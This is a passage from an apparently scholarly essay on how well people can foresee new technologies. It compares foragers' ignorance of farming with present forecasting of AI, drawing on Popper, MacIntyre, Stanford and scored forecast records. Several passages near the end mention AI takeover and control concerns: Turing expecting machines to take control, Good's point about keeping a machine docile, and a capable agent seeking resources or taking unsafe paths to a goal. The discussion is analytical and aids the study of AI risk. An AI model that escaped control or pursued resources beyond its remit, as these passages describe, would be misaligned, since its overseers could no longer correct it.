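*Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), one of the larger studies, estimated the height, body mass and limb proportions of 407 adults from foraging and farming populations in central and southeast Europe. It describes impaired growth after farming arrived, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

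Height depends on genes as well as food, however, and migrants brought farming to much of Europe. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict people's height from their genes alone. Predicted height was high among European hunter-gatherers and dropped sharply with the change to farming. Some of the height difference between the skeletons may therefore reflect the farmers' ancestry rather than their diet.

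Marciniak and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate genetic from environmental effects on height by comparing each person's actual height with the height their DNA predicted. In a sample of 167 prehistoric Europeans, early farmers were on average about 3.8 centimetres shorter than their DNA predicted, relative to the foragers before them. After the researchers also adjusted for genome-wide differences in ancestry, the gap shrank to about 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant. This is moderate evidence that early farmers in Europe grew up in worse conditions than the foragers, but how much worse is still uncertain.

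Skeletons can also mislead because they come only from people who died. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a mark of childhood illness on an adult skeleton belongs to someone who survived the illness. A population with fewer marks may just have lost more of its sick children before the marks could form. This is a bigger problem for signs such as tooth enamel defects than for height, although it affects both.

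People living through the decline would have noticed hungry years and sick children, but earlier generations had seen those too. They would not have noticed a loss of three or four centimetres in height if it was spread over many generations. The people best placed to notice the decline were those who could compare farmers with foragers living nearby.

### Foragers who knew about farming

Many foragers could make that comparison. *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic crop package* gives the standard estimate that farming spread from the Near East into Europe at about one kilometre a year, or some 25 kilometres in a generation. People ahead of the frontier could therefore have known of farmers long before farming reached them.

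Some hunter-gatherers went on foraging for a long time after farmers arrived. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports that hunter-gatherers with no farming ancestors were still living alongside farmers as late as 4300 BC. Others took up a crop without becoming farmers in the usual sense. *Barley (Hordeum vulgare) in the Okhotsk culture* describes barley among people in northern Japan who still lived mainly as hunter-gatherers between the fifth and tenth centuries AD. These people certainly knew of farming, but neither case proves that they considered it and refused, since farmers might have held the best land and barley might have grown badly so far north.

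Two popular books give such cases much more weight. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott argues that people grew crops and lived in villages for thousands of years before the first states. He adds that early states depended on grain because it is easy to tax, and that many subjects ran away when they could. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow argue that people moved in and out of farming over long periods, often by choice. They say, for example, that the builders of Stonehenge had given up growing cereals and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, but kept their cattle and pigs.

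Both books probably claim too much. Runaways leave few records, so Scott has to infer much about them from the states they escaped. The Stonehenge example depends on a shortage of cereal remains, which might have other causes. The historian Walter Scheidel has criticised Graeber and Wengrow for giving too much weight to ideas and free choice and too little to material conditions. This matters here because people may be free to give up farming while they are few, but not once they are too many for wild food to support.

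Still, some people knew farming at first hand and did not commit themselves to it. They could judge its near effects, such as the labour and the diet, and these may have been enough to make them prefer fishing, without their foreseeing that farming would lead to kings.

### Whether foresight would have changed anything

Farming spread despite such decisions because, Assadi argues, it produced more food from the same land and so could support larger populations. When farming societies grew and came into conflict with foragers over territory, they tended to win, and the foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone was a farmer. Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

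Assadi presents competition as a plausible reading of the evidence, and it fits the genetic evidence better in some places than in others. According to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*, farmers from Anatolia largely replaced the foragers of western and central Europe. In the Baltic region the change was gradual, and incoming farmers added little or no ancestry to the population, so local people must have taken up farming themselves. They could have done so under pressure or because they liked it. Even in western Europe, DNA shows that one population replaced another, but not how much fighting, disease or higher birth rates contributed.

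Assadi's point is compatible with deliberate cultivation. Even if every family that sowed a field knew just what it was doing, the worldwide result could still be one that nobody chose.

If one band of foragers had accurately foreseen Mesopotamian cities, with their taxes and epidemics, and had sworn never to plant anything, a neighbouring band could still have planted, and its descendants would have outnumbered the first band's. The foresight would have been useful to the first band, who might have moved to the hills or prepared for trouble, but it would not have prevented the cities. To prevent them, people across whole regions would have had to agree not to farm and keep to the agreement for centuries, and Assadi observes that global coordination was impossible with Stone Age technology.

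On Assadi's account, foragers would probably have ended up in a world they would not have wanted even with perfect foresight. This weakens the argument from farming, which implies that they ended up there because they could not see it coming. They would still have needed foresight to choose differently, since, as he notes, choosing a future takes both coordination and a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences. The foragers had neither, so we can't learn from their history how much better they would have done with knowledge alone.

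## Whether future inventions are unpredictable in principle

Since we have written records and experience of rapid change, the foragers' ignorance may be weak evidence of our own. But some philosophers have argued that nobody, however well informed, can predict new knowledge, because knowledge that could be predicted would not be new. If they are right, the similarity premise doesn't need an analogy, because we would share the foragers' ignorance even if we were unlike them in every other way.

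### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper, one of the best-known philosophers of science of the twentieth century, gave the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which we can predict its future course. Karl Marx was a historicist in this sense, because he expected capitalism to break down into socialism just as feudalism had broken down into capitalism. Popper summed up his refutation in five steps:

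1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the first three steps with Malthus, who could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population. Only these three steps matter for AI, because asking what one technology will do doesn't require a general science of history.

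The second step is decisive. Popper's short defence of it is that if knowledge grows at all, we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. He also gave a more formal argument that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To predict a result in full, the predictor would have to work it out, and would then already have it. Popper extended this argument to whole societies, whose members learn from one another and so form one large predictor.

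The argument does not apply to outsiders who already have the invention. A farmer from Anatolia who met foragers in Europe could have correctly predicted that their grandchildren would know how to grow wheat, because she already knew how. Humanity as a whole has no such outsider to consult about its future inventions.

Even so, the second step applies to fewer predictions than it seems to. A company testing a drug can't know the result before the trial ends, but it may know that it will have one by March. The philosopher Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, accepts that we can predict that a certain discovery will be made, and says only that its nature is "bound to be unfathomable". He points to a general trade-off between how detailed a claim is and how sure of it we can be. We may estimate a tree's height at about 25 feet, feel quite sure it is between 20 and 30, and be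 absolutely certain it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Similarly, it is fairly safe to say that computers will do more of people's work in 2050 than they do now, but much less safe to say which jobs they will do.

The third step is also open to question, because new knowledge can strongly influence history without determining it. It changes history only if people use it, and it may be easier to predict what a society will want than what its scientists will find.

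Popper allowed that economists can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. In the blog post *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani argues against readers who think Popper ruled out all predictions about people, using two predictions by the economist Javier Milei, who became president of Argentina in 2023. Milei predicted that if Argentina lifted its currency controls without a large boost to confidence, inflation would climb to 150 per cent or, in a bad case, around 450 per cent. He also predicted that technological progress would lead to an economic "singularity" of radical abundance, but gave no date. On Masrani's reading, only the singularity prediction is about the future course of history, so Popper's argument rules out only that one.

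Many predictions about advanced AI have no date either. No observation could refute such predictions, but they may still be true, and there may be good reasons to believe them. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is an example. It names no particular discovery, so a person can accept it without knowing in advance what will be discovered.

The complexity of societies sets a more ordinary limit on prediction. Popper compared the world to clouds rather than clocks. McDonough thinks we might predict the effect of a precisely specified economic stimulus over the next few years, but certainly not over 50 or 100. Fisher and Severini report that the economist Daron Acemoglu looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's impact. Such caution is sensible, but this limit is a matter of degree, and better data or methods might let us predict further ahead.

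Predictions can also change what happens. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where capitalism was weak and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted. A warning about AI might likewise turn out false because it persuaded people to prevent the harm, whereas foragers had no published forecasts of farming to react to.

### MacIntyre's wheel and the atomic bomb

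The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story set in the Stone Age. A man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle. Then he realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying what it is amounts to inventing it. He thinks the same is true of any radically new concept, in science as well as technology.

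The argument depends on how much detail the prediction must include. MacIntyre's forecaster describes the wheel's design. If he had said only that people would one day find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them, he would have predicted the wheel's function without inventing anything. Likewise, anyone who had watched birds could have talked about a flying machine without knowing anything about engines or the best shape for a wing.

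The atomic bomb is a good test, because H. G. Wells described one about thirty years before anyone could build it. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. He had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on the enormous store of energy in radioactive elements. Wells correctly predicted that bombs would use energy from atoms to destroy cities, but he got the design wrong. His bombs contain an invented element and go on exploding for days. The real bomb relies on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus and frees more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Nobody could have given that description in 1914, because scientists did not identify the neutron until 1932 or discover nuclear fission until the end of 1938.

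Rescher also mentions Soddy, but as an example of how badly experts forecast science. Soon after Soddy speculated about atomic bombs in a later book, the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan wrote that it was "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap. Millikan was wrong, but he understood Soddy's suggestion well enough to disagree with it. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that experts forecast badly than that inventions can't be described in advance.

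Describing what an invention would do is easier than having grounds to predict it. People have told stories about flying carpets as well as flying machines. Soddy had a reason to take atomic weapons seriously, because radium gives off heat for years and that energy must come from somewhere. Birds were evidence that something heavier than air could fly. For machine intelligence, the usual evidence is the human brain, a physical object that thinks, although Searle and others deny that a computer could do the same.

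Some functions are hard even to describe before the invention exists. Rescher argues that science progresses by creating new concepts, so Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics without first learning our science from the basics. Aristotle could not have predicted a machine that reads genes, though he could have imagined a way to tell which illnesses a child would get. People can describe a function early when they have long wanted it, as with flying, healing or killing. They have also long wanted something else to do their thinking, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out predicting superintelligence, which people have been describing for decades.

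His argument applies better to a technology's distant effects, because many of these are themselves inventions. A scribe who had heard about the printing press could have foreseen cheaper books, but to foresee copyright he would have had to come up with the idea himself. Farming led to states partly through writing and taxation, which people also had to invent. This would help explain why people who understood printing or nuclear physics could foresee the direct effects but miss so many of the indirect ones. If AI greatly speeds up research, many of its effects will depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

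Other distant effects of farming, such as epidemics in crowded towns, do not depend on new ideas. A forager who failed to foresee them was simply ignorant, and knowing more about disease would have helped her.

### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

We cannot list the ideas we have not had, but that doesn't show that any important ones are left. Showing that takes evidence, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford gathers some from the history of science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), his book on what he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but this is reliable only if they have considered the true theory. Stanford argues that in the past they repeatedly had not, even when the evidence available at the time would have supported the missing theory as well as the one they accepted.

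Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that all the parts of the body shed tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and produce the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material. August Weismann had this idea a generation later, but he thought that cells become different as an embryo grows because they receive different portions of the material. On Stanford's account, he overlooked the possibility that every cell keeps all the material and different cells use different parts of it.

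Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious alternatives to their fundamental theories. The historical-ignorance argument has the same form. People in the past failed to think of something important, and we are like them in the relevant ways, so we are probably failing too. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes a similar argument about superintelligence from Arbital, a website about AI. Arbital's argument is that people in the tenth century could not have conceived of all that people in the twentieth could do, though both were human, so we should doubt that we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

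Stanford has much better evidence about Darwin and Weismann than anyone has about foragers. Both men were trying to find the right theory, and historians can check their books and letters to see which theories they considered. Foragers were presumably not trying to forecast civilisation.

Several philosophers have replied that later scientists search more widely and with better methods. Michael Devitt argues that improved methods make scientists less likely to miss the right theory. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that the amount of scientific work has doubled every fifteen to twenty years, so most of the searching is recent. Stanford replies that science may also have become more conservative, because researchers now depend on grants and peer review, which tend to favour safe projects.

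People also search more widely for the effects of technology than they used to. Universities and companies pay people to think about what AI might do, and these people must miss less than foragers who weren't looking. But we can't easily tell how much they still miss. Rescher observes that we can estimate how much oil remains to be discovered because we know the extent of the earth, whereas we have no comparable way to estimate undiscovered knowledge. The number of possible effects may also grow as there are more technologies to combine, so forecasters could improve every year and still miss more effects than before.

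Another objection is that past failures are evidence about us only if the people who failed were relevantly like us. Sherrilyn Roush has argued that when scientists change their methods, the failures of the old methods are no longer good evidence about the new ones. The new methods may still be unreliable, but a list of past failures is not enough to show that they are. This objection weakens the historical-ignorance argument more than Stanford's, because a modern biologist, who like Weismann uses a microscope and has colleagues who criticise his theories, has much more in common with Weismann than either has with a gatherer at Ohalo II.

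If Stanford's reasoning applies to AI, it counts against detailed accounts of disaster as much as any others, since people may have overlooked alternatives to those too.

### Predicting a more intelligent agent

Superintelligence might also be unpredictable because, unlike crops, it could make plans. Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He later called this a problem that writers face whenever they consider the creation of minds greater than their own.

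Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. If a person could predict them, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

Yampolskiy's proof that people can't predict a system smarter than they are is convincing only if they would have to predict all of its actions. A beginner at chess can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a queen, without being a grandmaster herself. Yampolskiy similarly limits his conclusion, saying that we can't "precisely and consistently" predict the system's specific actions, and he allows that statistical prediction may do better than chance.

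Someone who can't predict the moves in a chess game may still be able to predict the result. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. As Yampolskiy acknowledges, they could predict that it would try to win. A beginner who plays a master can be almost certain that she will lose, and the stronger the master, the more certain she can be.

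This also partly answers *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ćirković and Walker, 2021), which argues that the universe will probably become less predictable as more of it comes under intentional control. An asteroid's path is easy to calculate until someone can push it. But if everyone who can push it wants it to miss the earth, we can be more confident than before that it will miss.

Bostrom gave a reply of this kind to Vinge, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes at length. He doubted that everything would be unpredictable after superintelligence arrives. He expected it to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought the world would come to reflect the values of whoever created the first superintelligence, since advanced technology would give them or their creation great power to reshape the world. A forecaster could then list the most plausible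 values and work out what kind of world each would lead to.

However, Deep Blue was unusually easy to predict because everyone knew its goal. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases we may know a system's goal only vaguely, for instance that it should "make the world better". Even then, we can expect a capable agent to seek energy and other resources, because they are useful for almost any goal. But we would still know little about what it would do with them.

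Chess is also unusual because a game can end in only three ways and the number of pieces lost doesn't matter. If a superintelligence set out to cure cancer, we might be confident that it would succeed but have no idea what else it would do along the way. Yampolskiy claims that most paths to a desirable result are unsafe or otherwise undesirable. He doesn't show that a superintelligence would take one of them, but we couldn't judge whether the outcome as a whole was good from its success at the stated goal alone. If several superintelligent agents had conflicting goals, we might not know which would succeed, just as a beginner can't tell which of two grandmasters will win.

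### Which ignorance is permanent

These arguments mostly concern one of the four kinds of ignorance, which is ignorance of what a technology will do. They give no reason to doubt that we can know whether a technology is possible once someone has described it. Its date may be hard to predict if it depends on discoveries nobody has made, but people sometimes predict the date of a discovery without knowing its content. We can't fully judge whether the result will be good without knowing the technology's effects, though we may know enough to prefer some outcomes to others.

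Less is permanently unpredictable than Popper's and MacIntyre's conclusions suggest. People will never be able to fully describe ideas that nobody has had yet, or effects that depend on those ideas. If machines ever become much more intelligent than us, we will also be unable to predict all their decisions. But no particular idea stays beyond our understanding for ever. Nobody could have explained the nuclear chain reaction in 1914, but by 1940 physicists were working out how to use it. The people who build AI may likewise come to understand effects that nobody can describe today, if they have time to learn before those effects occur.

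The same logical limit applies to trivial inventions as well as great ones. Nobody could have described the design of the zip fastener before somebody thought of it, and its effects on civilisation have been modest. Some of AI's effects likewise depend on future ideas, but we can't infer from this whether those effects will be large or small, or how much of what matters we can foresee.

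## How well people have foreseen new technologies, AI included

Logic alone does not settle how well people can forecast, so the similarity premise also needs to be tested against experience. If modern forecasters almost always fail, our written records and better methods have not made us much better at forecasting than the foragers were. The foragers left no forecasts to check, but modern futurists have published thousands, and a few researchers have scored them.

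### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities rate each item on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction" to "What were they thinking?" About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of at least "good", which he counted as accurate. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

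Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. The wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points to a second list of 25 innovations that they called less likely. They would have bet on some of these at up to five to one, which implies a probability of about 83 per cent, so they must have thought the hundred on the main list even more likely. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

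Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications came true, against less than half in every other field. He attributes the difference to the trends behind computing, which were already visible in 1967. The economist John Kay adds that projecting past progress in materials, transport and medicine forward from 1966, as the Hudson Institute did, would have led to forecasts of far more change than occurred. Electronics was the one large area where the forecasts would have been too low.

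Computing was the nearest thing to a technological revolution in those decades, and Kahn and Wiener identified its components better than anything else on their list. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the similarity premise. An advocate of the premise could reply that the computing revolution had already begun, so Kahn and Wiener were more like early farmers than foragers who had never planted anything. But the development of AI is also well under way, so the same comparison would apply to people today.

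### Larger samples, and why the scores are hard to read

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation Muehlhauser worked for, commissioned a bigger study to find out how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 forecasts for events at least ten years ahead from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and was able to check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1967 for 2000 could therefore be off by almost ten years in either direction and still count as a success.

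Of the 128 forecasts about technology, 47 succeeded, or 37 per cent. Kahn and Wiener's book had a similar success rate, with 12 out of 32. Forecasts about the economy did worst, at under 20 per cent. Forecasts made by extrapolating numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and those made by asking experts 16 per cent, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single report of 1964. One expert forecast was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

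Forecasters predicted dates that were too early about as often as dates that were too late. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, had found the same in an earlier sample. Like Albright, they also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but their data did not explain why.

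Mullins concluded that every forecasting method she could test did better than uninformed guessing. Muehlhauser isn't convinced. A random guess about whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same has one chance in three of being right. But there is no comparable figure for a prediction that people will hibernate by 2000, since nobody can say how many other things a random guesser might have predicted.

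*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives several other reasons why old forecasting records are hard to learn from. Forecasters rarly said how sure they were, and few of them expected anyone to check. Many predictions are also too vague to score. For example, the 1964 report expected automation to have produced "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. That forecast was right if a program that beats the world chess champion qualifies, but wrong if the machine has to be clever at most things.

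A forecaster's success rate depends partly on how difficult the predictions were, and someone who predicts only what everyone expects can score highly. A rate of 37 or 45 per cent therefore does not show that forecasting technology is hopeless or that it works well. The rates do show that forecasters who sounded nearly certain were often wrong.

### Rutherford, Szilard and famous mistakes

Muehlhauser observes that most people who argue about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with sceptics listing famous failures and believers listing famous successes. The sceptics' favourite example is Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, who told a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*,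 and it irritated him. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction.

Szilard applied for a patent the next year, but he didn't know which element would work, and the ones he tried failed. The discovery of fission showed that uranium would work, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

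Rutherford was thinking of firing particles at atoms one at a time, which used far more energy than it released, and he was right that this would never power anything. But he overlooked another route, much as the scientists Kyle Stanford describes overlooked other theories. Szilard found that route, so he had good grounds for thinking that nuclear power might be possible, but almost none for saying when. In 1933 he could not have known whether a suitable element would turn up in five years or fifty, or whether one existed at all. Similarly, an expert's confident claim that AI will never be built is weak evidence, because the expert may have overlooked a way to build it, but someone who sees how AI could be built still has little basis for saying when.

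People remember this story because a great physicist was so wrong and was proved wrong so quickly. The physicists who dismissed perpetual-motion machines were right, and few people tell stories about them. Selective memory can also favour futurists. The software engineer Dan Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions, of which 20 come true, can quote those 20 and seem prescient. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil have credited him with an accuracy of 86 per cent, but when Luu went through the predictions behind this figure, he put the accuracy at 7 per cent.

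### Scoring people who were not famous for being right

To avoid this bias, a researcher has to choose forecasters without looking at how accurate they were. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky chose the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because people admired them for their stories rather than their predictions. He had a stake in the result, since he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history and critics had replied that such forecasts are worthless.

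Karnofsky asked Arb Research to search about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein and score the predictions it found, most of which looked at least thirty years ahead. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, 47 per cent of Clarke's predictions were right, 44 per cent of Asimov's and 32 per cent of Heinlein's. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judges the three writers' combined record mediocre but far from hopeless.

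Luu thinks this is too generous. He counts a near miss as a miss, and he thinks some passages that Arb scored as correct are not predictions, such as a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. If every ambiguous case and near miss counted as wrong, the scores would fall to 40 per cent for Clarke, 35 for Asimov and 28 for Heinlein. Luu drew his own sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and took their predictions strictly as written. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, Kurzweil 7 and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score.

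Much of the gap between 45 per cent and 7 per cent comes from who was assessed and how strictly their predictions were marked. Luu accepts that the three novelists would beat his futurists even under a stricter rule. He also looked at people he remembered as good forecasters, which he admits is a biased sample. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions for the next several years right, and Microsoft executives in the 1990s described very accurately how important the web browser would become. Yegge and the executives knew their subjects in detail, whereas the futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas to everything.

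Arb's data can also be used to compare two of the four kinds of ignorance. The data separate predictions about what a technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for the first group, so subtraction gives the totals for the second group.

| Writer | What technology could do | How it would interact with the economy or culture |
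|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

All three predicted capabilities better than effects. Together they were right about half the time on capabilities and about a third of the time on effects. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and some of the predictions about capabilities may have been easier, such as Heinlein's that time travel is impossible. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from Bostrom's view in *The Future of Humanity*, and it is better evidence that our ignorance is limited to effects than a few famous cases such as printing and the bomb.

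### Thinking machines before computers

As far as we know, nobody described farming to foragers thousands of years before it began, but people have been describing machines that outdo their makers since at least 1863. That year the English writer Samuel Butler published the letter "Darwin among the Machines", which argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that people would one day be to them what horses and dogs are to us. He foresaw that people would come to depend on machines too much to give them up. But the machines he knew were steam engines and watches, and he had no idea how a machine might think.

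Alan Turing anticipated machine learning in 1950, when he proposed building a machine that could learn and then teaching it like a child. In a lecture the following year he said that once such machines existed they would not take long to outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He was less accurate about timing. He had guessed that by about 2000 a computer with a memory of roughly a billion bits would be able to pass for a person in a five-minute conversation about 30 per cent of the time. Computers had that much memory more or less on schedule, but programs that could pass convincingly took roughly another quarter of a century.

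Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried in 1960 about machines that learn to play games better than their programmers. He warned that if we use a machine that acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He had no method for making sure of this, but his warning still describes well what many AI researchers fear.

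In 1965 I. J. Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion appears in *Superintelligence*, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

These four men described a capability and a danger long before anyone could build the machine, but they did much less well on dates and methods. None of them described a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. Muehlhauser argues in another study that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than technical solutions, because economic incentives depend on what machines can do, not how they do it.

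However, the four are a selection of successes. The blog post *Welcome to the Future* reproduces Clarke's list of inventions that people had expected. The list includes flying machines, submarines, robots and artificial life, but also invisibility, levitation and communication with the dead, so an early description doesn't show that an invention is on its way.

### The recent record of AI forecasts

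For a long time people were too optimistic about AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took almost forty. More recently, several large car companies promised that by 2021 they would have cars that could drive themselves under most conditions, but they did not deliver them.

Recent forecasts of progress on standard AI tests have instead been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for experienced forecasters to predict scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best system to improve from about 7 per cent to about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50 per cent. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the typical expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical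 Olympiad in 2030, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in such tournaments) expected it in 2035. Systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert on its panel was again substantially underestimating progress.

These results are better evidence than most of the older records, because the forecasters answered precise questions within a few years of the outcome. They count against the idea that excitement about AI makes forecasters overestimate its progress. They also show that people who follow a technology closely can badly misjudge how fast it will advance. But the forecasts were about test scores, and someone could predict every score correctly without knowing how the systems would affect employment or politics. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published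 predictions with dates attached, running to 2050, and promised to score them every year (Brooks 2019). If more people did this for the effects of AI, it would be much easier to study how well people foresee them.

### Missed paths and missed obstacles

The long history of technology makes some people much more confident that AI will arrive than any of these records would justify. Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think AI is bound to transform society, from "weak" ones such as Bostrom, who think it probably will if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

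They trace the strong view to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal production to a "Law of Acceleration", and he later predicted that the rate of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's version is more careful in allowing that each technology grows quickly and then levels off. But he claims that a new technology always takes over when an old one slows down, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He extends the curve back to the beginning of the universe and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s.

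Kurzweil concludes from past revolutions that we can foresee the next one, which is nearly the reverse of what the historical-ignorance argument concludes from some of the same revolutions. Neither conclusion follows from the history alone. A curve through past events doesn't explain why the next technology must arrive in time, and Adams's law seemed as well supported to him as Kurzweil's does to its defenders. Fisher and Severini add that believing AI is inevitable can help to bring it about, since companies and governments that expect AI will compete to build it first. If a forecast partly causes its own success, that success is poor evidence that history was heading that way.

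Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, take the opposite approach. They use "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten things that must happen for it to arrive by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen. For instance, they give a 60 per cent chance that someone invents the algorithms, 16 per cent that computing costs fall far enough, and 70 per cent that war doesn't derail the work. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4 per cent.

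They admit that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to get a low number, so they check whether they have missed other paths to the same result. They think they haven't, because their steps are general enough to cover many ways of building AGI. But Rutherford, who wrongly ruled out nuclear power, might have said the same about his reasons.

The same check applies to anyone who thinks advanced AI is nearly certain, because obstacles are as easy to overlook as paths. The obstacles needn't be technical. Kay notes that automated grocery stores, also forecast in 1967, had become feasible but that people didn't want them. A graph of computing power also leaves out wars and regulations, which take up two of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps.

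Whether a missed obstacle or a missed path to success changes an estimate more depends on the starting figure. Suppose Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have missed an obstacle that AI has only an even chance of getting past. Their estimate falls only from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. If they have instead missed a separate path with a 4 per cent chance of success, it rises more than tenfold, to over 4 per cent. For someone who starts at 95 per cent, the same obstacle would halve the estimate, while a missed path could add at most five points. Our ignorance is therefore a reason to distrust both very low and very high estimates. People who use the foragers to argue for taking AI more seriously usually mention only the missed paths.

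### How much of the foragers' ignorance we share

The early descriptions of thinking machines confirm that we differ most from the foragers in judging whether the technology is possible. We are only slightly better than they were at judging when it will arrive. We can watch AI improve and extrapolate, which worked fairly well for computing after 1967. But informed people have misjudged the dates of particular AI achievements by decades in one direction and by many years in the other, so a narrow range of dates for superintelligence deserves little trust.

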